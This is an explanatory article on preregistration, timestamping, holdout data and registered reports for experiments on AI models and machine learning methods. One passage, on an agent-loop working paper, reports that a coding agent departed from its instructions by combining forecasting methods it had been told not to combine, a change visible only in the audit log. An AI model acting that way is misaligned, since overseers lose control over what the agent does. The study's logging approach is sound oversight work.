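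A signed timestamp is usually accurate to within seconds. A Bitcoin date can be wrong by an hour or two, and the author may have to wait hours for it, but it doesn't depend on any company staying honest or in business. An experiment with AI agents may take only minutes, so a Bitcoin date often can't show whether the plan or the results came first. An author can use both methods for the same hash. The advantage of a registry is that readers may be able to see what else the author has registered.

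### A trial that waited for a random number

All four sources show that a plan existed by a certain time, but they don't rule out that the data already existed, so an author could still run the experiment before writing the plan. A public random number helps by giving the official data an earliest possible date.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a Randomness Beacon that publishes a new signed random number, called a pulse, every minute. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) reports a trial called SPECFORM that used the beacon. The trial tested whether two language models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, write more similar programs from the same psychological theory when it is written as labelled instructions instead of ordinary prose. It had 16 blocks of two slots each, one for the instructions and one for the prose.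 Each model translated five theories in every slot, which made 320 requests.

Panossian completed the plan on 4 August 2026 and sealed it with a signed timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. The plan specified one pulse that NIST would publish two hours later. After NIST published it, Panossian's software hashed the pulse together with the hash of the sealed plan. The first 16 bits of the result determined which slot received the instructions in each block. The rules did not allow a second pulse or a second draw. If the software had failed to fetch the pulse or verify its signature, the trial would have stopped.

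There are 65,536 ways to assign 16 blocks, so Panossian could not have fitted the analysis to the assignment unless someone at NIST had revealed the number in advance. A Bitcoin date can be off by about two hours, so the signed timestamp is better evidence that the seal came first. The significance test also relies on the draw. It compares the observed result with the results under all 65,536 assignments, which is valid only if every assignment was equally likely.

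The plan divided the trial into two stages, one for changes to a single input of the programs and one for changes to two inputs at once. Neither stage supported the hypothesis, and only 19 of 108 planned checks passed. In the second stage, labelled instructions brought the two models' programs closer together, and in one of the two planned analyses this was significant even after a correction for 20 tests. In the other analysis, the effect was 0.07, below the required 0.15. The sealed plan required both analyses to succeed, so Panossian could not present the better one as a confirmation, which would otherwise have been tempting.

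Sealing the rules still left some discretion. Under those rules, a stage was invalid if it failed any of 13 validity checks. The second stage failed one because three computations timed out and Panossian had to repeat them. Panossian still reports the stage as a valid null result, arguing that the repeats did not affect the data. This seems reasonable, and the stage doesn't support the hypothesis whether it is counted as null or invalid. But Panossian departed from the wording of a sealed rule after the results were in, and readers can see this only because Panossian published the rule and explained the departure.

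Panossian had also sealed and abandoned three earlier attempts. Each has a dated record of why it ended, written before the next attempt began, and Panossian states that nobody had read any results. Even so, the earlier attempts could have taught Panossian which parts of the design were fragile, and Panossian acknowledges that this knowledge may have influenced the thresholds in the fourth plan. Panossian disclosed the attempts voluntarily, and the cryptography does not show that there were only three.

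### Weaker records

Several other papers from 2026 describe plans as registered or sealed although the evidence for the date is weaker.

Sometimes only the author can vouch that the plan came before the data. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether an AI agent returns to its earlier behaviour when someone restores its original description of itself. A private repository dates the decision rule to 16 April and the experiment to 18 April. Tallam acknowledges that this order is "self-asserted" and expects a later public archive to make it checkable, but the archive can only show that the files existed when it received them, which was after the experiment. The earlier dates it preserves came from the author's computer.

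The program also differed from the written rule. The rule required a clear effect in both models tested, but the program would have accepted an effect in only one. Tallam corrected the mismatch 42 seconds after the program produced its result. Both models had passed, so the error did not change the outcome. A timestamp on the written rule would not have revealed the error, which is a good reason to seal the analysis program along with the plan.

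Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, tested a small model that answers questions about databases and passes the difficult ones to Claude Opus 5.5. They hashed each registration when they wrote it, but kept the files private and dated them only in their own repository. For the first test, and for a set of predictions about other models, the registration and the results entered the repository in the same commit, so even the authors' own record can't show which came first.

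The first registration required a cost saving of 30%, and the measured saving was 29.9%. This narrow failure is some indirect evidence that the registration was honest, since someone who wrote the requirements after seeing the results would be unlikely to have chosen 30%. Later registrations have recorded times before those of their results, but sometimes by only three to seven minutes. A signed timestamp, unlike a Bitcoin date, could have confirmed such a short gap. Memon and colleagues say they will use an external registry in future.

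A genuine hash can also come too late to prove that the plan preceded the data. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* measures how a language model's errors accumulate over a 400-step record-keeping task. In the first experiment, three trial runs suggested the main test, and the author formally sealed the plan only after reading a table of the results. The paper therefore doesn't call this test preregistered. It repeats the analysis without the three trial runs and adds a replication on a second machine. The error rate rises in both, which is more convincing than the late seal.

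Two follow-up experiments shared a plan that the author committed before either began. The author and others, including an AI coding assistant, looked at the first experiment's results three times, when the second had completed 1, 5 and 10 of its 20 planned pairs of runs. According to the paper, nobody looked at the second experiment's data before it finished or changed the experiment. But a disappointing first result could have given the author a reason to stop the second early or redesign it. The plan's timestamp doesn't record who looked at which results, so the operator would need an access log to show this, or would have to keep all the results locked until the last run.

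*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) is the most careful of these papers. In its experiment, AI agents inherited six notes and could check the sources of only two before making a decision. One note contained a restriction that a newer source had lifted, and agents rarely checked that note. For the first three runs, Nakayashiki hashed the plan and dated it with OpenTimestamps before starting, but put the files on OSF only afterwards. The paper labels this "not a preregistration".

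That label is stricter than necessary if the question is only whether the plan came first. But before those runs, the public could see neither the plan nor how many other plans Nakayashiki had sealed. For later runs, everything was deposited before they started, which closed this gap. In the first run, making agents check the outdated note raised the share of decisions that matched the current source by 74 points. In four later experiments with plans deposited in advance, the gain was between 62 and 89 points. If the early result had come from picking a lucky plan, the later gains should have been much smaller.

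### Sealing eight plans and revealing one

Suppose the email company makes three yes-or-no predictions about whether its new training method will improve accuracy, reduce false alarms and shorten training. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers. The company writes a plan for each combination, adds a different salt to each file, and gets a genuine timestamp for all eight hashes. It then runs the experiment, publishes the file whose predictions were right and deletes the other seven.

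The file passes every check from the four steps, because it matches its hash and the date is earlier than the data. If each answer was equally likely, an honest forecaster would have had a 12.5% chance of getting all three right, but the company was certain to have a correct file because it had sealed one for every combination of answers. Ten predictions would need 1,024 files, which a script can write and seal in minutes. The salts make the deception harder to detect, because even someone who found the other hashes couldn't tell what the files contained.

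The company could do the same with analyses. Three choices, such as which metric to use, whether to drop failed runs and whether to exclude short emails, also give eight plans. If the method has no effect and the eight analyses are independent, at least one will give a false positive 34% of the time. Readers would see only one analysis, with a sealed plan. This is still p-hacking, and it may be more harmful than the unsealed kind because the seal gives readers a reason to trust the result.

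SPECFORM's design offers some protection. The hash of the sealed plan helped determine the assignment, so eight different plans would have produced eight different assignments. The same draw also set identifiers inside the requests, which would make it hard to pass off data from one plan as data from another. Someone who wanted to cheat would therefore have to run a separate experiment for each plan. That would be a serious obstacle in a clinical trial, but a much smaller one when an experiment consists of 320 requests to a language model.

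### A public log that counts commitments

To stop this attack, readers need to know how many plans the author sealed, which a public log can record. Before the experiment, the author enters the hash under a verified name and a study title, and the log assigns a date and a number. Entries are permanent, and anyone may keep a copy of the log, so an operator who deleted an entry would risk being caught. By a fixed deadline, the author has to open each commitment or report it as abandoned and explain why. Journals would accept only plans from the log and would state in every article how many commitments the author had made for that study.

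The company could still seal eight plans, but readers would find eight entries for one experiment. If it opened them all, readers would see that the predictions contradict each other. If it failed to open seven of them by the deadline, readers could count those as failed predictions. For analysis plans, a program could count the unopened entries as additional tests when it corrects the significance threshold.

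The rules need to cover a few ways around this:

- Authors should have to publish abandoned plans too, unless there is a strong reason for secrecy. Otherwise the company could report seven plans as abandoned because of "technical problems", and nobody would learn that they contradicted the eighth.
- Each entry should be the hash of a single file. OpenTimestamps combines many hashes into one, and the company could do the same with its eight plans, log the combined hash and later open only the part it liked.
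- The deadline should run from the date of the commitment. If it ran from publication, an author who published nothing would never have to open anything.

The biggest remaining weakness is that one group can enter several plans under different names. Eight employees could each enter one plan, or a company could give each of its agents a separate account. The log could require every entry to name the responsible institution and give a grant or ethics approval number where one exists, but much machine learning research has neither a grant nor ethics approval. Registered reports are less exposed to this problem, because an editor reads the plan before the experiment and would notice eight contradictory versions. An author could send each version to a separate journal, but would then have to get each one through peer review.

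## Preventing trial runs when experiments are cheap

A dated plan is only binding if its author didn't know the outcome when writing it. Suppose the email company trains both spam filters over a weekend without telling anyone, and the new method scores 0.4 points higher. On Monday it writes a plan that requires an improvement of more than 0.1 points instead of 0.5. It seals the plan with a genuine timestamp, enters it in the public log as its only plan for the study, and runs the experiment again. The result will be identical with the same seeds and probably close with new ones. The plan is older than the official data and the program returns "supported", but the company chose the threshold knowing that the method would pass.

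### Does preregistration still help at a dollar a run?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined six political personas with four price increases and collected 100 answers for each combination, or 2,400 in total. All the experiments in the paper took minutes and cost very little. They argue that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

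Vaccaro (2026) quotes that remark in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and argues the opposite. The cost of recruiting people used to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher could try, and she argues that preregistration must now set that limit. To show how many versions a researcher could search through, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She varied the model, the prompt, the question and other details to get 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some, the models showed a stronger effect than people usually do, and in others they showed no effect or the reverse. At a dollar and 30 seconds each, running every version would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. A researcher could then report three models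 that happen to agree and present this as a robustness check.

The two papers are partly about different kinds of studies. Horton and colleagues treat simulations as a kind of theory, useful for finding ideas that researchers must then confirm with people. If a human experiment follows, that is the one to preregister. But Vaccaro is also concerned with studies of how AI agents themselves behave, where the cheap experiment is the evidence and no human experiment will follow. For those studies, she is right that low cost makes a safeguard more necessary.

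Her reply doesn't show that a dated plan is enough, though. Vaccaro acknowledges that researchers can explore widely and then preregister whatever worked, so her template includes questions about how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. They must also attest that data collection hasn't begun, which she concedes "does not guarantee compliance". The questions should help with honest researchers, who may not realize that trying 15 prompts matters. A dishonest researcher would have to lie instead of just leaving something out, which is riskier but still easy. The template also requires the exact version of each model. This helps others repeat the experiment, but researchers can usually already try a model that has an exact version number.

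Economic theory suggests that honest researchers also lose out when private runs are possible. *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, by Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little, models a researcher who runs experiments in private and reveals only the ones she likes. When p-hacking is at its worst, she does better in outcomes that limit it, presumably because readers otherwise stop believing her. Announcing a plan can help bring about such an outcome even if nobody enforces the plan. However, the model assumes that she announces it before seeing any results, and a private trial run breaks that assumption.

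*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies someone who publicly commits to one experiment but can run more in private. If extra runs could help her case and her audience is unsure enough about how many she can run, she can't get the full benefit of her commitment. Cheap computing creates this uncertainty. A careful researcher therefore has her own reasons to want an experiment whose outcome she could not have known in advance.

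### Waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet

One way to get such an experiment is to run it on a language model that nobody has released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, proposes this for research in which a language model supplies the data, for example by judging from food diaries whether people ate less after a diet programme. The protocol has four steps:

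1. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, trying as many versions as she likes.
2. She registers the final version, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
3. She waits for the release of the first eligible model.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The template follows the questions on AsPredicted. These are its main additions to an ordinary preregistration:

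| Field | What the researcher specifies | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | Model families, limits on price or quality, and what to do about a new family, precise enough for an outsider to apply | She skips a model that gives the wrong answer |
| Outcome | A formula that uses only valid answers, and a definition of "valid" | She reinterprets ambiguous answers |
| Conditions | The full prompt and all settings, such as how random the answers are | She rewords the prompt for the new model |
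| Invalid answers | Whether to retry or drop them, and how many it takes to abandon the model | She abandons a model because of its result |
| Sample | The dataset, its version and the number of items | She drops inconvenient items |

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no true effect. In one, models classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so an honest analysis should find no AI reviews. In the other, models compared food diaries from 100 pairs of consecutive days to identify the day with fewer calories. Nobody had changed their diet between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time.

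The team ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies. Some of the prompts were leading, such as one that described the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. A manipulation counted as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

On the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration succeeded, and 17 of those configurations failed on the next model (73.9%, 95% CI about 54% to 88%). On the diaries, 32 of 44 failed (72.7%, 95% CI about 58% to 84%). Most of this analysis was retrospective, using existing models, but the team also followed its own protocol. It registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed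 on Grok 4.20. Seven cases on one model can't establish a precise rate, but the result is consistent with the others.

### What the protocol leaves open

Four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one successful manipulation. Better models alone therefore don't solve the problem, and anyone who waits for a new model without committing to a configuration can search again.

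The definition of success also matters. Thomas and colleagues used fixed thresholds instead of p-values. On the diary task, a significant result would have required the model to pick the second day 59% of the time, and only two of the 44 successes reached that level. A model guessing at random would have about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times out of 100. Some of the "manipulations" may therefore have been luck, which wouldn't be expected to carry over to the next model.

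In the published scores for the diaries, about 24% of all valid configurations passed the threshold, compared with 27% of those that had worked on the previous model. Knowing what had worked before was therefore almost useless, which is the protocol's aim. For the reviews, the figures were about 12% and 26%, so searching on the old model still gave the researcher an advantage.

A researcher trying to game the protocol could register the configuration with the strongest result on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of these choices still failed on the next model. If all the eligible models came from one company, at least 50% failed, though the samples were small. A strict rule for abandoning models could create another loophole, because each discarded model gives the researcher another chance with the next one. A model's developers and early testers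 can use it before its release, so the protocol can't prevent them from doing trial runs unless it excludes the models they have access to.

To check whether the protocol also hid true effects, the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did when it repeated the task on resampled data. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next model, with a median of about ten days.

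### Registering five projects and reporting one

Suppose a manipulation carries over 27% of the time and a researcher registers five independent projects, each with its own manipulation. All five fail with probability 0.73^5, or about 21%, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.73^5 ≈ 79%

The table shows how this changes with the carry-over rate. The 14% rate comes from the registered test (one in seven), and 40% is the highest rate consistent with the results for cunning researchers.

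| Carry-over rate | One project | Five projects | Ten projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 54% | 79% |
| 27% | 27% | 79% | 96% |
| 40% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

Projects that use the same new model aren't independent. No manipulation succeeded in either task with Claude Opus 4.8, so all five projects would have failed together. But the registered test shows how someone could register several projects and publish only a success. Six configurations had succeeded on the diaries with the previous model, GPT 5.4. If someone had registered all six separately, one would have succeeded on Grok 4.20, and they could have published it with a genuine preregistration written before that model existed. A more patient researcher could register one project per release and get through five in about ten weeks.

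Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration and that registries already limit it. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo. A group could still register under several names, as with the public log from the previous section.

### Keeping the data out of reach

The next-model protocol doesn't help the email company, because the company doesn't use a language model to measure its results. It can keep the data unknown instead. A trial run does little harm if the final test uses data that had no part in the trial. The company may still learn from the trial that its method works, which is the purpose of a pilot study, but it can't learn how chance will affect the new data. Suppose the company tries 200 useless variants and picks the one that looks best. On fresh emails, that variant has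 only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement at the usual threshold.

There are three main ways to arrange this.

| Method | What it costs | What leaks through repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| A third party keeps holdout data | Fewer data for the rest of the study, and somebody to look after them | Each score gives a hint about the holdout data, so later attempts can fit them |
| The researcher collects new data after registering | The time and money for another round | Nothing from the old data, but she can discard a bad round and collect another |
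| A locked evaluator scores a limited number of attempts | Setting it up, and possibly stopping before the best method turns up | Every score guides the next attempt, and a new search starts with a new budget |

**Holdout data with a third party.** Setting data aside can greatly reduce statistical power in a small study. If the psychologist explored half of her 266 participants and tested her hypothesis on the other half, her power to detect a difference of 2.4 words would fall from 90% to about 63%. The loss matters less in large datasets, but the third party has to limit how often researchers test against the holdout data. Since it knows the number of attempts, it can set a maximum in advance and correct the significance threshold for that number. It should also answer only "pass" or "fail", because researchers could use exact scores to decide which small changes to keep.

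Keeping holdout data untouched doesn't stop a researcher from choosing an easier question. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post, gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, since few posts do. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who switches from predicting the number of shares to predicting whether a post will get at least ten will report an impressive result, even if they switch before opening the test data.

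According to a World Bank blog post on pre-analysis plans, Coffman and Niederle suggest that if an experiment is cheap enough to repeat, researchers can explore in the first round and confirm in the second. Low cost then becomes an advantage. In computing, however, the second round must use new data, not just new random seeds. The email company could register its plan in May and test both filters on the emails that customers receive in June. The plan should name the month, because otherwise the company could quietly switch to July's emails if the June test went badly.

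In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) lets an AI agent search openly but fixes how it is scored. The agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into a better forecast of economic growth in the euro area. It could edit only one file. A separate program, which it wasn't allowed to change, scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt, including failures. Each search had a limit of about 200 attempts, but the script checked the limit only between sessions, so three searches used 232, 228 and 201.

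After the searches ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the final methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| Search | Data used in the search | Holdout data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three methods did worse on the holdout data than in the search. Run 2 appeared to halve the error in the search but reduced it by only 19% on the holdout data, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Because the holdout had only 36 quarters, the improvements in Runs 1 and 2 could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.13).

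The log also showed that the agent departed from its instructions. Shin had told it to tune one particular method and not to combine it with others, but as improvements became harder to find, all three searches moved towards different or combined methods. The program checked only the score, so it couldn't prevent this, but a reader of the log can see when it happened.

Despite these precautions, the language model may have learned about economic growth after 2016 from its training data, and an agent with internet access could download the figures. Shin recommends cutting off internet access during the search and describes holdout results as a guardrail, not proof. Holdout data also lose their value if researchers consult them, revise the method and consult them again. Even with only one look at each run, publishing only Run 2 would have been misleading, because Shin would have used the holdout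 scores to select it. Collecting another holdout of the same length would take nine years.

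## Applying results-blind review to machine learning research

Many machine learning papers offer a new method, and most readers want to know how well it performs. Suppose a paper describes a way to train language models at half the usual cost. Thousands of people should use the method if it works, but few will need the description if it doesn't. A reviewer who can't see the results therefore misses much of what the paper contributes. Reviewers in psychology face this problem less often, because a question such as whether exercise helps memory is worth answering whatever the result.

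Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, object to treating benchmark performance as a proxy for scientific progress, though they accept that shared benchmarks have served the field well. Researchers who have to beat the best score leave out their negative results, and other groups then waste time repeating them. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the website of a later workshop, authors also add unrelated improvements to beat that score, which makes it hard to tell what the main idea achieved.

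### Which studies can be accepted on their design

The objection about scores applies mainly to new methods. For any study, reviewers can ask whether they would still want to publish it if the result went the other way.

| Kind of study | Can the design alone justify acceptance? |
|---|---|
| New method | Sometimes, if there are good reasons to expect it to work, or if many people already plan to use it |
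| Benchmark comparison of existing methods | Yes, if each method gets a fair chance, since users need to know which one wins |
| Ablation (removing one part of a system to see whether it matters) | Yes for a widely used system. For a new method, it depends on whether the method itself is worth studying |
| Scaling prediction (forecasting a large model's performance from smaller ones) | Yes, if the plan states how large an error would count as a failure |
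| Study of model behaviour | Yes for a specific hypothesis, no for open-ended exploration |
| Safety evaluation | Yes, if a decision depends on the answer and the test could have detected the danger |

Studies of model behaviour are hard to classify because they often begin without a hypothesis. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a dialogue between two invented philosophers, gives the example of a 2019 study of a language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model could transfer what it had learned from one language to another, even between different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. The sceptic asks how anyone could have foreseen these findings. The defender replies that such work may be exploratory, in which case researchers don't need to register it. A later study could register the prediction that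 structural similarity also matters in a newer model.

Safety evaluations are in one respect the best fit for the format, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the result whatever it is. But a low score on a test of dangerous abilities may only mean that the evaluators prompted the model badly. The plan therefore needs a positive control, such as checking that the test detects the ability in a model already known to have it. Evaluators also should not withhold an urgent warning until Stage 2 is over.

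### Three workshops

Computer vision researchers tried the format in a workshop at the 2019 ICCV conference. CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers from that workshop. Larger versions followed in 2020 and 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The organizers called the format "pre-registration", but reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments, so these were registered reports in the sense used here.

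For the 2021 workshop, authors first submitted a proposal of up to five pages, without experimental results. If reviewers accepted it, the authors presented it at the workshop and then ran the experiments. They had to submit a full paper to the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research* (PMLR) within about six and a half months of the decision. In the second review, reviewers checked for "a good-faith attempt to complete the experiments". This standard is much looser than the one at PCI Registered Reports, where reviewers can reject a paper for an unapproved change to the procedure. An author who quietly changed the main metric might still have met the workshop's standard.

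PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers. Judging by the titles, many of them tested a new method, for example for tracking objects in video, so the researchers proposing these methods were willing to be reviewed without results. The workshop's programme doesn't give the number of accepted proposals, but it lists eight contributed talks, and all except one on competing agents in games have a matching paper in the volume.

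*Pre-registration in a nutshell* lists ten accepted proposals for 2021, with identification numbers as high as 29. If the organizers numbered submissions in order, they may have accepted about a third. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022) introduced a volume of results from 2021 in *Preface*. The NLP dialogue appears to be mistaken in saying that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had seemingly led to no publications.

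According to NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), the workshop organizers presented a summary of positive and negative results from the earlier papers, but the published abstract gives no figures. The workshops therefore show that machine learning researchers can write a plan, have it reviewed and finish the study, but not yet whether the format lowers the rate of positive results in machine learning, as it seems to in psychology.

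### What is available in 2026

The workshop series appears to have ended. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, mention only the 2020 and 2021 editions at NeurIPS, and describe them as small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences. They report that AI venues don't require preregistration. A venue could offer registered reports without requiring them, but no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted them for its main track.

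Some journals offer forms of results-blind review that machine learning researchers may be able to use. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*, Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) say that *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, which covers systems that suggest products, films or news, allows preregistration. They describe this as a decision to publish based on the research plan. *Nature*'s expansion of registered reports in June 2026 covers comparisons of methods, so it could in principle include machine learning. But when the Center for Open Science's list of journals offering the format had just over 250 entries, a column in Interactive AI Magazine noted that only a handful focused on computer science and none was dedicated to AI.

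Software engineering has gone further. In 2020, the Mining Software Repositories conference began reviewing study plans in partnership with the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, which considers the finished studies. Besides in-principle acceptance, exploratory studies can receive a weaker "continuity acceptance". Reviewers approve the question and initial methods, but check the implementation and later analyses before the journal commits to publication. Machine learning venues could use continuity acceptance for work on new methods, although it gives authors less protection from a reviewer who dislikes the result.

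### Two proposals for registering plans

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposes what to preregister for different kinds of language processing papers. For experiments, analyses and reproductions, researchers would state their hypotheses, the data and why they chose them, how they will split the data, the model's settings, and how they will measure and analyse the outcome. For an error analysis, in which people look through a system's mistakes, they would state which errors they expect, how they will sample the outputs and who will judge them. This should make it harder to fill a paper with hand-picked successes. For a new dataset, they would record its original purpose, and for a survey, they would specify their search terms. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think only opinion papers are a poor fit for preregistration.

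They also recommended registered reports, but knew of no journal in their field that offered them. When they searched the field's main archive for "preregister" and "preregistration", they found only four papers.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose a shorter form that researchers fill in twice, with no reviewer involved:

- **Before training:** the research question, the outcome to predict, the information used to predict it, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics, and the methods used for comparison.
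- **Before testing:** the final method and how the researchers trained it, including random seeds and computing budget, whether they have already accessed the test data, any secondary analyses, and any changes to the first set of answers.

The second part suits machine learning well. Training often reveals a good reason to change the plan, and researchers may do so if they declare the change before they see the test results. They may also wait to choose a type of model, as long as they don't use the test data to choose it.

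Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students in 90-minute sessions. Each student had to predict teenage depression from a survey of US high-school students with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Beforehand, the students received the training data with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could examine each variable but not how the outcomes related to the predictors.

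Several students had trouble committing to a plan. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and others were vague about how they would fill in missing values. One student had planned to replace missing values with the average and later decided the most common value would be better, but kept the average because it was already on the form. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure.

The team then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was disappointing. Three described steps that reused the test data, such as changing the settings and testing again. They had already used the form, so they had not learned from it why the test data should be used only once. With six students and no comparison group, the study can't show that the form improves research, but it suggests that withholding the test data would work better than asking people not to reuse them.

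Hofman and colleagues suggest that saving the completed, dated forms in a code repository could be enough. This would help honest researchers keep track of their plans, but readers would have to trust the author about the dates.

### Objections from machine learning researchers

Developing a new method is exploratory. Nobody can list in advance every idea they will try, and van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that many important hypotheses come from looking at data. The solution is to register only the final comparison. Researchers can develop the method freely on training and validation data, then submit a plan for testing it. If they can't predict the best settings, Bell and Kampman (2021) suggest in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that they can register the procedure for choosing them.

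Exploratory results still need to be labelled as exploratory. In the NLP dialogue, Ann and Bob both expect a certain technique to beat its rivals, but a rival does better on three datasets. Ann publishes this result as if she had predicted it. Bob looks for other datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins. The sceptic argues that Ann's behaviour is less harmful and that strict rules might push her towards Bob's. The defender would let Ann publish her finding as exploratory, which seems the better answer. A plan that names the datasets would also stop Bob from searching for favourable ones.

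The reuse of old datasets is a harder problem. The sceptic points out that if researchers had to register before the data were collected, each dataset could support only one registered study, and few papers in language processing introduce new data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest collecting a new test set to confirm a finding, or registering a human evaluation of the system's output. Human evaluation is especially convenient because it produces new judgements even if the texts are old.

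**Review is slower than the field.** The 2021 workshop took 33 days from the proposal deadline to its decisions, including a week for reviews and a week for authors' replies. Scheduling reviews in advance could shorten the first round at other venues. Researchers who can't wait that long can register a plan without review, but they lose the promise of publication. As Van Miltenburg and colleagues note, authors with an accepted plan can still publish if another group publishes first. The other group can still get the credit, though. A new method may also make the planned comparison outdated within months. The authors should then keep the planned comparison and add an exploratory one with the new method.

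Many failed methods teach little. There are endless ways to alter a neural network, most of them don't help, and a journal that published every failure would be unreadable. A failure is more useful if theory or earlier experiments gave good reason to expect success, because it then casts doubt on that reasoning. It is also more useful if other groups were about to try the same method. In both cases, the study needs to be precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. Reviewers can judge all of this from the plan, so they can reject weakly motivated methods at Stage 1.

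Van Miltenburg and colleagues, and Bell and Kampman, argue that expensive computing is a reason to review the plan first, because reviewers can catch a design flaw before anyone pays for the run. The sceptic in the dialogue replies that this saves computing but not working hours, because researchers have to do the reviewing. The defender answers that commenting on a draft takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that the same reviewers will read the finished version faster. But registered reports can also raise the computing bill, because reviewers may ask for enough runs to get a clear answer.

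### A plan for one claimed improvement

Suppose a doctoral student has finished developing a new way to train programs that sort customer reviews into positive and negative. She believes it is more accurate than the standard method. Her Stage 1 plan covers only the final comparison of the two methods.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method is more accurate than the standard one |
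| Data | Three named collections of film, restaurant and book reviews. The test sets contain reviews posted in the month after acceptance |
| Tuning | 20 settings for each method, with the same limit on computing time, chosen by validation accuracy |
| Runs | 18 pairs, with both methods trained from the same random seed in each pair |
| Outcome | Accuracy averaged over the three test sets, new method minus standard method |
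| Smallest gain of interest | 0.5 percentage points |
| Quality check | On the usual test sets, the standard method comes within one point of its published accuracy |

The quality check also guards against unequal tuning, since a badly trained baseline would probably fail it. Nobody can try out the final test in advance, because it uses reviews that don't yet exist.

The number of runs depends on how much the difference between the methods varies from one pair to the next. In her trial runs on validation data, the standard deviation was 0.8 points. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of pairs she needs is roughly

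(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.8² / 0.5² ≈ 15.8

This rounds up to 16. A t-test accounts for having to estimate the standard deviation. With that test, 16 pairs would give about 77% power and 17 just under 80%, so she plans 18, which gives about 82%. With only five pairs, she would detect a true gain of 0.5 points about a third of the time. If the standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 0.8, she would need about 37 pairs, so reviewers should ask where the 0.8 estimate comes from.

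Her verdict depends on the 90% confidence interval, which matches a one-sided test at the 5% level:

- If the whole interval is above zero, the new method is more accurate. She may claim a gain of more than 0.5 points only if the whole interval is above 0.5.
- If the whole interval is below 0.5, any gain is too small to matter, even if it is real.
- If the interval includes both zero and 0.5, the result is inconclusive.

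If the new method makes no difference, she also has about an 82% chance of showing that any gain is below 0.5 points. This makes the plan easier to accept, since a null result would probably be informative too.

Suppose the average gain turns out to be 0.15 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The interval runs from −0.16 to 0.46, so any gain is too small to matter. The film reviews alone might show a gain of 0.6 points, and in a standard article she could have made that the main result. Here she can report it only as an exploratory finding, and the journal publishes the paper anyway.

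The study takes 76 training runs, 40 for tuning and 36 for the comparison. It would cost $760 at $10 a run, but $7.6 million at $100,000 a run, which few reviewers could reasonably demand. For very large models, researchers could register the repeated comparison at a smaller scale and then register a prediction for a single large run. One run can't show how much the result would vary, but its result could still contradict the prediction.

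### Alignment research that a score grades

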